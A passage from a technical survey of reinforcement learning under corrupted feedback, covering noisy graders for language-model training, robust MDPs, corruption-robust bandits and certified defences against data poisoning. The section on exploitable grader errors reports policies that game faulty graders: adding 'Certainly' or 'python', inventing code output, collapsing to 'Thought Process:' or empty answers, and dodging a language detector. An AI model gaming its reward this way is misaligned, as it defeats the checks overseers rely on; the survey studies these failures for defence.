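The backward correction replaces each reported reward with (reported reward − FP) / J. With FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, a reported 1 becomes 1.29 and a reported 0 becomes −0.14. On average, a correct answer receives 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one receives 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. But when J is 0.1, the two corrected rewards differ by 10, which makes training unstable.

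The forward correction multiplies each answer's contribution to the gradient by FN if the grader accepted it and by FN − 1 if the grader rejected it, where FN is the fraction of correct answers the grader rejects. Suppose FN is 0.2 and FP, the fraction of wrong answers it accepts, is 0.1. Correct answers then contribute 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 on average, and wrong ones contribute 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. The update pushes the model away from wrong answers and needs no estimate of FP. To estimate FN, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers. If the grader accepts 300 answers and rejects 700, and the small model overturns 7 of 70 sampled rejections, then about 70 of the 700 rejected answers are correct. Counting all 300 accepted answers as correct too, FN is about 70 / 370 = 19%.

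Both corrections have to come after GRPO's normalisation, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel any earlier rescaling of the rewards. Constant error rates don't change the average direction of the update, so it is unclear what needs correcting. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

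The gains were modest with real graders. Across four models and six mathematics benchmarks, the forward correction raised the average score by 1.4 to 2.4 points over an uncorrected rule-based grader. Using a language model as the grader instead lowered the average score by 1.2 to 11.5 points. The gains were much larger in a test with artificial errors, where FP was 0.2 and FN was 0.05 or 0.45 depending on the answer's format. Training with the forward correction finished at 31.9. Uncorrected training finished at 17.6, below the untrained model's 20.3, even though J was at least 0.35 for every format.

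*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates a single pair of error rates from a small labelled set and likewise assumes that J is positive. Such corrections can fail when errors depend on the question. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the wrong entries in the answer key were the model's own typical mistakes, and the forward correction didn't help even when it used the true error rates.

### Errors that a policy can seek out

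Egashira and colleagues call a grading error random if it depends on nothing about the question or the answer except whether the answer is correct. A systematic error depends on a feature such as a format or a keyword, so a policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect grader. The keyword scores that Gupta and Joshi quote come from these experiments, where the score with a perfect grader was 85.6%.

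| Fault in the grader | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, mostly with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer in English | Slower learning |
| Accepts answers within a fixed relative error | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to 0.6% |

False negatives did less damage because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the grader rejected English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by repeating English words.

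The two keywords had different effects because they usually appeared in different kinds of answers. Answers that began with "Certainly" mostly contained sound reasoning. Answers with "python" contained code that the model never ran, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to answers containing the keyword. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out.

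The grader's initial error rate doesn't predict any of this. Suppose 20% of answers are correct, 5% are wrong but contain the keyword, and 75% are wrong and lack it. The grader accepts only 5 of every 80 wrong answers, so J is 0.94. But wrong answers with the keyword earn the same reward as correct ones, so training doesn't favor the correct ones. As wrong answers without the keyword disappear, FP approaches 1 and J approaches 0. In another test, Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted numerical errors to one side of the true answer. The grader made fewer mistakes at first, but the training outcome was worse, probably because the one-sided reward pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

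Using a perfect grader on one step in ten was enough to repair most of the damage in the runs that had levelled off, but preventing the collapse required using it on one step in two. The keyword usually remained in the answers. Once every answer contained it, the faulty grader gave them all the same reward and no longer influenced training, so the model learned only from the perfect grader.

Policies also exploit grader faults that nobody introduced on purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language model as grader in which 94.26% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". With another such grader, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers. Retraining that grader on the inputs that had fooled it prevented the collapses, but a new search found inputs that still fooled it 9% to 31% of the time.

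Weak software tests were less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training on tests that passed some incorrect programs but still had J above 0. The share of false positives didn't grow in three model families, although nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. The leaks depended on the task, and the policies apparently found no general way to exploit them.

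### Why a corruption budget doesn't fit

If a policy keeps returning to a state where the grader is wrong, each return adds to C, so a bounded budget doesn't describe this case. Egashira and colleagues' runs had 500 steps with 256 answers each, or 128,000 rewards. If a policy gives wrong answers with the keyword from step 50 onwards, C is about 115,000, and an additive bound of √T + C guarantees almost nothing. Assuming that a fixed fraction of rewards is corrupted doesn't work either, because the fraction depends on what the policy learns.

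*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) ties corruption to states instead of rounds. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and in some states the two differ every time the agent visits. In the paper's example, a household robot observes a high reward whenever it stands in the shower. The robot can't tell from its observations whether standing there is valuable or its reward signal is faulty.

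The paper's no-free-lunch theorem shows that, without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can do well in every case. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that over 1,000 steps the best policy would earn 1,000 and the worst 0. Now suppose every true reward r is replaced with 1 − r, while the observed rewards stay the same. The agent sees the same data and behaves the same way, so if it earned G before, it now earns 1,000 − G. Its regret is 1,000 − G under the original rewards and G under the reversed ones, so it is at least 500 in one of the two. Avoiding the shower doesn't help the robot, because the reward for baking cakes might be the false one.

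One solution is to get feedback about a state from other states. A fault in the shower can't falsify what a supervisor in the kitchen reports about the shower. If at most q states are faulty and the agent receives reports about the shower's reward from 2q + 1 states, most of the reports are correct. With two faulty states, five reports are enough, provided the reports from the states without faults agree. For a language model, the equivalent is a check that the answer's wording can't influence, such as comparing only the final number with a reliable answer key.

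Another remedy is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among all states with a high observed reward instead of seeking the highest. Suppose 10,000 states have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another 100 appear to give 1 but really give 0. An agent that maximises observed reward goes to a faulty state and earns nothing. An agent that picks at random among states with an observed reward of at least 0.9 chooses from about 1,000 correctly observed states and 100 faulty ones, and earns about 0.86 on average. If there were no faulty states, it would earn about 0.95 on average, which is 0.05 less than the maximising agent would earn.

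More generally, let x be the share of states that are faulty, and let the threshold be 1 − y. If at least a share y of states truly reach the threshold, the average reward is at least (1 − y) × (1 − x/y). This bound is highest at y = √x, where it equals (1 − √x)², or 0.81 if 1% of states are faulty. The bound assumes that the agent can reach any state it picks and stay there. The method also fails when good states are rarer than faulty ones. With 10 good states and 100 faulty ones above the threshold, the agent picks a good one only 9% of the time, and correct answers to hard questions can be that rare.

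Random errors have been analysed for language models trained with GRPO, but Gupta and Joshi find no comparable theory for exploitable errors. They count only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

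## Guarding against an environment that differs after training

An agent can learn from uncorrupted feedback and still fail, because the environment may change after training. A robot may train in a simulator with slightly inaccurate friction, and a shop's visitors may behave differently next year. The defences against false data don't address this because, as Ye and colleagues explain, they are designed to find the best policy in the environment behind the corrupted data, and that policy may do badly after a small change. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) that optimal policies can be very sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities.

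### Planning for the worst case

A robust MDP replaces each transition distribution with an uncertainty set U(s, a). The set usually contains every distribution within a distance ρ, called the radius, of the nominal distribution, which holds during training. A policy's robust value is its lowest expected reward under any transitions in the set. The policy's expected reward is guaranteed to be at least this value as long as the real environment stays within the set.

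The worst-case Bellman equation adds a minimum to the ordinary one:

V(h, s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + min over P′ in U(s, a) of Σ P′(s′) × V(h+1, s′) ]

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1, so its nominal value is 9. We measure distance by total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With a radius of 0.1, the worst case moves a probability of 0.1 from the good state to the bad one, so the guaranteed value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

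With many next states, a direct search over all the distributions in the set would be slow. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent formula with a single unknown number α, which lies between the lowest and highest next-state values:

max over α of [ Σ P(s′) × min(V(s′), α) − ρ × (α − lowest V) ]

In the example this is 0.9α − 0.1α, which is largest at α = 10, where it again equals 8. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, similarly found that robust planning takes practically no more computation than ordinary planning when the sets are based on another distance, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Rewards can also have uncertainty sets, and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) gives these a separate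 radius.

### Why the sets have to be independent

The worst-case Bellman equation uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the choice of distribution for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for any other. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proved that the main results of dynamic programming carry over under this condition. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains why. For a fixed policy, an imaginary adversary that picks the transitions faces its own MDP, in which its "action" in each state is the choice of distributions there. The adversary can therefore work backwards one state at a time, as the agent does.

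Most results on learning assume a separate uncertainty set for every state and action. A weaker form of rectangularity requires independence only between states, so the distributions for different actions in the same state may be linked. The best policy may then need to be randomised.

An example adapted from Grand-Clément's notes shows what goes wrong when states are linked. Two states depend on the same unknown number p, between 0 and 1. In the first, the agent earns 1 − p on average. In the second, it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble worth 2p − 1 on average.

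- If the agent always starts in the second state, the worst p is 0 and it should refuse the gamble.
- If it is equally likely to start in either state, accepting the gamble half the time guarantees an average of 1/4 for every p. Always refusing guarantees only 0, because p could be 1.

The best action in the second state therefore depends on where the agent might have started, and a single table of state values cannot represent that dependence.

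Even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on the classic puzzle of whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to the start. In the proof, each point is a state, and only the start gives a reward, which is 1. The adversary picks transitions along the network's links, but the probabilities entering each state must also add up to 1, so it cannot choose each state's transitions independently. To keep the reward as low as possible, it has to delay every return to the start. The lowest conceivable reward is possible only if a route through all the points exists, so computing the worst case would solve the puzzle.

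### How much data a robust policy needs

Shi and colleagues assume a simulator that returns honest samples of the next state for any state and action. The agent discounts later rewards by γ per step. To find a policy whose guaranteed value is within x of the best possible, the number of samples it needs is of the following order, ignoring logarithms:

- Ordinary MDP: SA / [ (1 − γ)³ × x² ]
- Total variation: SA / [ (1 − γ)² × max(1 − γ, ρ) × x² ]
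- Chi-squared distance: at most SA × (1 + ρ) / [ (1 − γ)⁴ × x² ]

The chi-squared distance sums the squared changes in probability, each divided by the nominal probability. The upper bound for total variation matches a lower bound, but for chi-squared distance a gap remains between the two bounds for most radii. The table uses γ = 0.99 and gives the number of samples as a multiple of what an ordinary MDP needs, leaving out constants.

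| Radius ρ | Total variation | Chi-squared, lower bound | Chi-squared, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 7 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 10 | 150 |

(The same radius describes different sets in the two cases, so the columns don't compare equally strong guarantees.)

Under total variation, robustness can reduce the amount of data needed because it makes the values of different states more similar. At each step, the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability ρ, so the benefit of being in a good state lasts only about 1/ρ steps. Shi and colleagues prove that robust values differ between states by at most 1 / [ γ × max(1 − γ, ρ) ]. For ρ = 0.5 that is about 2, whereas ordinary values can differ by up to 100. The learner therefore averages quantities that vary less. But part of the saving comes from an easier target, because an error of x = 1 is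 larger relative to a range of 2 than to a range of 100.

With the chi-squared distance, rare events matter more. If a bad next state has nominal probability p, the worst case can raise this to p + √(ρ × p × (1 − p)), which is about 0.0101 for ρ = 1 and p = 0.0001. An event that occurs once in 10,000 samples therefore lowers the guaranteed value about 100 times as much as it lowers the ordinary value, and a learner whose data doesn't yet include it will overestimate its guarantee. Under total variation, the worst case adds ρ to the probability of the bad state, however rare that state was in training.

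The same analysis applies when the learner has an uncorrupted log instead of a simulator. If the rarest combination of state and action makes up a fraction v of the records, 1/v replaces SA in the bounds.

### When training never shows the states that matter

Without a simulator or a good log, the agent has to explore the training environment. Researchers then measure robust regret, which is the gap between the best guaranteed value and the guaranteed value of the agent's current policy, summed over T episodes.

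Suppose every training episode leads to a state worth 10. A total-variation set with radius 0.1 also allows a 10% chance of reaching a state that never occurs in training, where one action is worth 5 and the other 0. The guaranteed value is 9.5 with the right action and 9 with the wrong one. The agent can only guess which action is right, so it loses 0.25 per episode on average, however long it trains.

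In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024), Lu, Zhong and colleagues call this the curse of support shift and prove that, without further assumptions, every algorithm has regret of order ρHT on some problem. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) extends this impossibility result to games between several agents. Dong and colleagues had earlier claimed regret of order √T for total variation, but Lu and colleagues found an essential flaw in the proof.

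Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that some state has an optimal robust value of 0. One example is a failure state that the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing. The worst case then sends the agent to a state where it has nothing to learn. Under this assumption, their algorithm needs on the order of

min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA / x²

samples. With S = 10, A = 2, H = 10 and x = 0.1, that is 2 million for ρ = 0.1 and 400,000 for ρ = 0.5. They apply the result to inventory control, where the failure state is an emergency that ends normal operation. The assumption is much harder to justify for a shop whose worst visitors still buy something.

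*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a limit on the supremal visitation ratio, which compares how often the agent visits a state after the change with how often it does in training. If a state occurs in one training episode in 10,000 but in 10% of episodes after the change, the ratio is 1,000, and collecting 100 observations of the state takes about a million training episodes.

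Their algorithm, ORBIT, works much like UCBVI but uses the worst-case Bellman equation. The exploration bonus makes the agent optimistic about the training environment while it plans for the worst change to that environment. ORBIT handles uncertainty sets defined by total variation, KL or chi-squared divergence, and its regret grows more slowly than T when the ratio is bounded. The paper also proves lower bounds that contain the ratio. If the ratio is unbounded, learning can take exponentially many episodes.

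*Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) makes neither assumption. It uses KL and chi-squared sets, which exclude transitions that never occur in training. For chi-squared sets, it reports a sample complexity of order H⁵ × (1 + ρ) × SA / x², with a matching lower bound. Its KL bound contains the factor exp(2H²), which is about 10^87 for H = 10, so the bound has no practical use for tasks of that length.

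A designer using these sets would be safer assuming that rarely visited states still matter in long tasks. Ghosh and colleagues argue that such states don't cause trouble, which is plausible for a single step, since a chi-squared set with ρ = 1 can raise a probability of one in a million only to about one in a thousand. But such increases can multiply over several steps, and He and colleagues' bounds for the same sets include the visitation ratio. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) studies the same regret with function approximation, which is meant for state spaces too large for a table.

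### Are worst-case policies too cautious?

The main objection is that these policies give up too much reward to protect against changes that are unlikely to happen. In the online shop, the guide is worth 0.84 and the ad 0.6 if visitors behave as they did in training. If a total variation radius ρ limits how many interested visitors could become indifferent, the guide's guaranteed value is 0.84 − 0.8ρ. The ad's value stays at 0.6 because it already leaves everyone indifferent. The robust policy therefore shows the ad for any radius above 0.3. If visitors' behavior then doesn't change, the shop gets 0.24 less reward per visitor than it would have from the guide.

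The worst case also accumulates over an episode. If the adversary can divert the agent to a failure state with probability 0.1 at every step, the agent gets through ten steps only 35% of the time. A rectangular set makes the guarantee even more cautious because the adversary can choose the worst case in each state separately. In the example with the shared number p, it can choose p = 1 in the first state and p = 0 in the second. The guarantee then drops from 1/4 to 0, even though p must actually be the same in both states. A rectangular set that contains all the realistic changes still gives a valid guarantee, but it may be far too low.

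One can choose the radius from data. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use the observed history to build a confidence region that contains the true transition probabilities with a chosen probability, then plan for the worst case within it. For a shop with 10,000 honest records of the guide, a radius of about 0.01 would cover the sampling error. But this protects only against errors in estimating the old environment. A radius for future changes has to be based on something else, such as differences between past years.

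Another option is to replace the fixed limit with a penalty. The adversary may then choose any distribution, but β times its distance from the nominal one is added to the expected value. In the earlier example with values 10 and 0, using the chi-squared distance and β = 2.25, the adversary moves 0.2 of the probability to the bad state. This lowers the expected value from 9 to 7, and the penalty adds 1, so the robust value is 8. Large changes remain possible, but the penalty reduces their effect on the robust value. The designer still has to choose β, and the robust value is no longer a plain lower limit on reward.

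Researchers also model the links between states directly. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that such links arise naturally when transition probabilities share parameters, but Bellman-type equations then typically fail. In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) identify a class of linked sets that avoids the general hardness result and give algorithms that evaluate a policy's worst case. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) accounts for real disturbances being correlated and continuous over time, and its experiments show a better balance between performance and robustness. These seem the most convincing replies to the objection when a designer knows what causes the changes. Without that knowledge, a modest rectangular set is easier to compute with and to justify.

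### Which guarantee a designer needs

A platform with fraudulent clicks but stable visitors needs a corruption guarantee. A robot that learns in a trustworthy simulator and then works in a real building needs a robust MDP. Someone who trains on a log that others could have falsified, for a market that may change, needs both. (If only the agent's observations are false at run time, while the environment stays the same, the designer has to test for that separately.)

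Existing work only partly combines protection against corrupted feedback with protection against a changed environment. For offline learning, Ye and colleagues (2023) weight each trajectory for distribution shift and multiply its corruption by that weight, so one budget covers both. If the transitions changed permanently after training, however, every accurate record would count as slightly wrong, and the budget would grow in proportion to the size of the log. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) studies environments that react to the agent's own policy, as customers might adapt to a shop's offers. Its method retrains repeatedly on data of which a fraction epsilon is false, using a robust average of the gradients. Neither approach plans for the worst case in an uncertainty set.

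For total variation, a designer can guard against both corrupted records and a changed environment by enlarging the radius. Suppose a log has 1,000 records of an action, and an adversary may have falsified the next state in at most 50 of them. The false records shift the estimated distribution by at most 0.05, so a set of radius 0.15 around the estimate contains every distribution within 0.1 of the one that uncorrupted records would have given. If the log shows a state worth 10 in 90% of records and a state worth 0 in the rest, the guaranteed value is 7.5, compared with 8 for a radius of 0.1, before any allowance for sampling error. The limit of 50 has to hold for each action separately, because an adversary limited only to a share of the whole log could concentrate its changes on this action.

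## Checking a claimed guarantee and pricing the protection

The limit of 50 false records per action is easy to miss because the guaranteed value of 7.5 looks the same whether or not the limit holds. Theorems about corrupted feedback often depend on conditions like this, so anyone deciding whether to rely on such a theorem should check its conditions before comparing its bound with others.

### Seven checks on a theorem

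The order matters, because there is no point in computing the constants of a theorem about the wrong adversary.

1. Find out whether the adversary acts before or after the learner draws its action. A theorem about an action-blind adversary doesn't cover click bots. The learner's own records won't reveal the mismatch, since a misled learner can still have good reported rewards. It shows only in feedback that the bots can't reach, such as purchases by verified customers.
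2. Take one realistic attack and work out C by the paper's own definition. If bots erase 1,000 clicks in a million rounds, C_chosen is 1,000 but C_rms is about 31,600. A bound that looked small may turn out to be useless once this number goes in. A bound in C_chosen also holds with C_max in its place, but the reverse isn't true.
3. See which rewards the definition of regret uses. If a bound allows unlimited false rewards and yet contains no C, it almost certainly measures regret on the reported rewards. Clean regret can be higher by up to 2 × C_max.
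4. Look for C among the algorithm's inputs, because an abstract may leave it out. CW-OFUL, for example, needs C to set its weights. If the designer enters too small a value, the guarantee is lost without any warning.
5. Test the model on trustworthy feedback. A linear model is wrong if its predictions for some group of ads stay too high or too low however much data it gets. Even a small error in every round uses up part of the budget before anyone attacks.
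6. Look for a step that searches all policies, all models or a complicated confidence set without a method for doing so. Experiments with a simplified version of the algorithm are another warning sign, because the theorem may not cover that version.
7. Enter real numbers in the last line of the proof that still has its constants. If the result exceeds the most the learner could lose, the theorem guarantees nothing at that scale.

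Powers of d and H can matter more than the term with C. He et al. cite an earlier bound for linear bandits of order d^2.5 × C / Delta + d⁶ / Delta². With d = 10 and Delta = 0.1, the term without C is 100 million. The corresponding term for CW-OFUL, d² / Delta, is 1,000. In an MDP, doubling the episode length H multiplies a factor of H³ by eight.

A low power of d in a bound can also mislead if another constant depends on d. A greedy algorithm listed by He and colleagues doesn't need to know C and has regret of order (√(dT) + C) / λ₀, where λ₀ measures how much evidence the available actions provide in the direction where they provide least. If feature vectors have length at most 1, λ₀ can't exceed 1/d, so with ten features each unit of C adds at least 10 to the bound, at least as much as a dC term would add. If two features always have the same value, λ₀ is 0 and the bound is infinite. A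 designer can spot this problem in the platform's records before running anything.

### What a tolerance of 1,000 costs

Suppose a platform runs CW-OFUL with d = 10 features for T = 1 million rounds, and average rewards lie between 0 and 1. No learner's regret can then exceed 1 million. By giving uncertain observations less weight, CW-OFUL achieves a regret bound of d√T + dB, up to constants and logarithms, where B is the amount of corruption the designer chooses to tolerate.

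The clean term d√T is 10,000. Tolerating 1,000 units of corruption adds 10,000, which doubles the bound. Tolerating 10,000 units adds 100,000 even if nobody attacks, because the bound depends on the tolerance, not the true corruption. At a tolerance of 100,000, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss of 1 million, so it guarantees nothing. A multiplicative bound, d√T + dB√T, guarantees nothing once the tolerance reaches about 100, and at 1,000 it is ten times the largest possible loss.

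The next table includes the logarithms and constants that this calculation omits. One column multiplies the additive bound by ln T = 13.8, a plausible logarithmic factor. The last column uses the constants and logarithms in He and colleagues' proof, for a failure probability of 0.01, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and weights and features of length at most 1. For a positive tolerance, the bound in the last column is about 623,000 + 2,490 × B. A dash marks an empty bound.

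| Tolerance B | Additive | Multiplicative | Additive × ln T | Additive, published constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 138,000 | 484,000 |
| 10 | 10,100 | 110,000 | 140,000 | 648,000 |
| 100 | 11,000 | – | 152,000 | 872,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | – | 276,000 | – |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | – | – | – |
| 100,000 | – | – | – | – |

With a single logarithm, the additive bound is vacuous at a tolerance of 10,000, and with the published constants it becomes vacuous at about 150. The learner may lose far less than these bounds allow, but the theorem guarantees nothing better than the last column. A high tolerance also reduces the reward the learner earns, as it did for the two ads with widened intervals.

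More data can make up for a higher tolerance. Suppose the platform wants the bound on its average loss to be at most 0.01 per round, again without constants and logarithms. It then needs the following number of rounds:

| Tolerance B | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 2.6 million |
| 10,000 | 13.7 million |
| 100,000 | 111 million |

This works only if the adversary's budget doesn't grow with the length of the run. If bots falsify 0.1% of clicks for as long as the platform operates, the bound on the average loss stays above d × 0.001 = 0.01, so no amount of data is enough.

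The platform can also spend money on security, for instance by counting only clicks from logged-in visitors. With ten features, each false click it can rule out in advance lowers the simplified bound by ten clicks. But security measures can fail, and a designer who lowers B because of them loses the guarantee if more false clicks get through than B allows. It seems safer to lower B only for attacks that the measures make impossible, and to keep B large enough to cover attacks that they only make harder.

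These figures assume the worst case, and a particular platform may be easier to protect. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives a test for linear MDPs, in which the designer solves a convex optimisation problem to find out whether an attacker could force a chosen policy on the learner with total corruption that grows more slowly than T. The answer depends on how the target policy relates to the features of the environment. In experiments that approximated real environments as linear MDPs, the test accurately predicted which attacks would succeed. Even if a platform passes, an adversary may still be able to lower its reward without forcing any particular policy.

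### Counting votes to certify a policy

A regret theorem has to allow for the worst problem that meets its assumptions. For a single trained policy, a designer can instead compute a certificate, such as the number of false records that provably can't change a given decision. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, introduced such certificates for policies trained on a fixed log. Their method works with any training algorithm that chooses from a list of actions:

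1. Assign every trajectory in the log to one of u parts, using a fixed formula that depends only on that trajectory. Changing one trajectory then never moves another.
2. Train a separate policy on each part.
3. In every state, let the policies vote, and take the action with the most votes.

Adding or removing a trajectory affects one part, so it changes at most one policy's vote. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old trajectory may have been in one part and the new one may go into another.

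Suppose 50 policies vote on the next action in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. In some state, 34 vote to go forward, 12 to wait and 4 to go back, and ties go to the action listed earlier. Changing a vote from "forward" to "wait" reduces the lead of 22 by two. The agent still goes forward after 11 such changes, when the vote is tied at 23, but waits after a twelfth makes it 22 to 24. The agent will therefore go forward despite any 11 additions or removals of trajectories, or any 5 replacements, whatever the false trajectories contain. In general, the number of additions or removals an action can withstand is half its lead, rounded down, with one vote first subtracted from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie.

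The same count applies to a log that may already contain false trajectories. If attackers replaced at most 5 of its trajectories, the uncorrupted log would have led to the same action. The certificate shows only that the attack didn't change the action, which may still be a bad one.

With 50 parts, even a unanimous vote withstands at most 25 changes to the log. Wu and colleagues' Freeway log contains 121,892 trajectories, so 25 changes amount to about 0.02% of it, the largest share they report. For the game Breakout, they report 0.01% of 209,049 trajectories. Withstanding changes to 1% of the Freeway log would require at least 2,438 parts of about 50 trajectories each, and policies trained on so little data might play badly.

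Splitting the log further may not always be necessary. The simple count assumes that one false trajectory can completely change the policy trained on its part. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) avoids this pessimistic assumption by using knowledge of the individual models. In some cases, it gets stronger guarantees from 10 parts than from 1,000. The result is for classifiers trained on flipped labels, so it doesn't directly apply to policies trained on false trajectories.

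The vote is easiest to overturn in states where the policies disagree. Wu and colleagues therefore also add up votes over the last few states. In their example, six policies split 3 to 3 in the current state, so one change could reverse the action. The total over the last seven states is 36 to 6, a lead of 30. Each change can corrupt at most one policy, which reduces the lead by at most 14, so the action survives two changes.

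Adding up votes works well in Freeway, where the right action seldom changes from one moment to the next. It does badly in Breakout and in Highway, a driving simulator, where the agent has to react quickly. The table gives average rewards without an attack for a standard deep Q-learning method with 50 parts.

| Game | Ordinary training | Vote in the current state | Votes over four states |
|---|---|---|---|
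| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 |

(The Breakout score for ordinary training varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 117.)

Certifying each action does not bound the reward the policy will earn, so Wu and colleagues work out which actions an attacker could force in each state and follow every path that could result. With 34, 12 and 4 votes, up to 11 changes leave only "forward" possible, 12 to 15 also allow "wait", and 16 or more allow all three. The lowest reward on any path is the certificate. This search requires a deterministic environment, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the length of the game, so they stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout.

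### Differential privacy as a defence

Differential privacy protects the people whose records a training method uses. A randomised method is differentially private, with parameter g, if changing any one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^g. The usual definition also allows a tiny additive term, which the figures below leave out. Training methods can achieve differential privacy by adding random noise to every update. The policy then reveals little about any one record, and an attacker who falsifies one record has little influence on the policy.

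If rewards can't be negative, changing one record leaves at least a share e^(−g) of the expected reward. An attacker who changes r records makes r single changes, each of which can multiply the guaranteed share by e^(−g), so at least e^(−rg) of the expected reward remains.

| Changed records | g = 0.01 | g = 0.1 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.005% | Almost 0 |
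| 1,000 | 0.005% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

With g = 0.01, the guarantee falls below half after 69 changed records. The loss in an additive regret bound grows only in proportion to C, so such a bound is better suited to thousands of false records. A smaller g makes the privacy guarantee weaken more slowly as records are changed, but it requires more noise, which lowers the reward even without an attack.

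In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into certificates for actions and for expected reward. They use a variant of differential privacy that gives tighter limits when training involves many noisy updates. For each game, they train 50 noisy copies of a policy, run each copy ten times, and compute a lower limit on the expected reward after an attack. Their method also works with random environments and continuous actions, which COPA's path search can't handle.

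The table shows their results for deep Q-learning. The last column gives the average number of poisoned trajectories that an action survives.

| Game | Training | Reward without an attack | Poisoned trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | – |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | – |
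| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

In Freeway, the noisy policies tolerate about six times as many poisoned trajectories as COPA at a similar reward. In Breakout, they tolerate only slightly more than COPA at a similar reward, and raising the number tolerated from 7.6 to 16.9 lowers the reward by another 52 points.

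Liu and colleagues also report a much larger difference for total reward in Freeway, where they certify that the reward falls by less than half with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. These percentages probably exaggerate the improvement, because Liu and colleagues' Freeway log has 976 trajectories, while the original COPA log has 121,892. If the percentages refer to these logs, they correspond to about 70 and 10 trajectories. The reward certificate applies to the average over the random training noise, so a single trained copy could do worse.

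Privacy increases an online learner's regret. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026) studies a learner whose rewards may change in every episode and that sees the full reward function after each one. Over T episodes, the regret is of order T^(3/4), and privacy adds terms of order T^(5/8) and √T. For a million episodes, leaving out all other factors, the main term is about 31,600 and privacy adds about 6,600, or 21%. For 100 million episodes, privacy adds 11%. The omitted factors include the strength of the privacy guarantee, so the actual increase may be much larger.

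Privacy seems to add little regret partly because the comparison is with a non-private method whose regret is also of order T^(3/4). When rewards and transitions depend on the same features, other non-private methods achieve regret of order √T, and √T is only 1,000 for a million episodes. One of these methods recalculates its estimates from old records in every episode, and each recalculation can reveal a little more about those records. The private algorithm limits this leakage by updating its policy only once per batch of episodes.

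He's guarantee is a weaker form called joint differential privacy. Changing one visitor's record may change what that visitor sees, but it can have only a limited effect on what others see. A single bot therefore has little influence on other visitors, but the protection weakens exponentially as the number of bots grows. If the guarantee also limited the effect on a visitor's own recommendations, they could hardly respond to that visitor's situation, and regret could grow in proportion to T.

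### Certificates for altered observations

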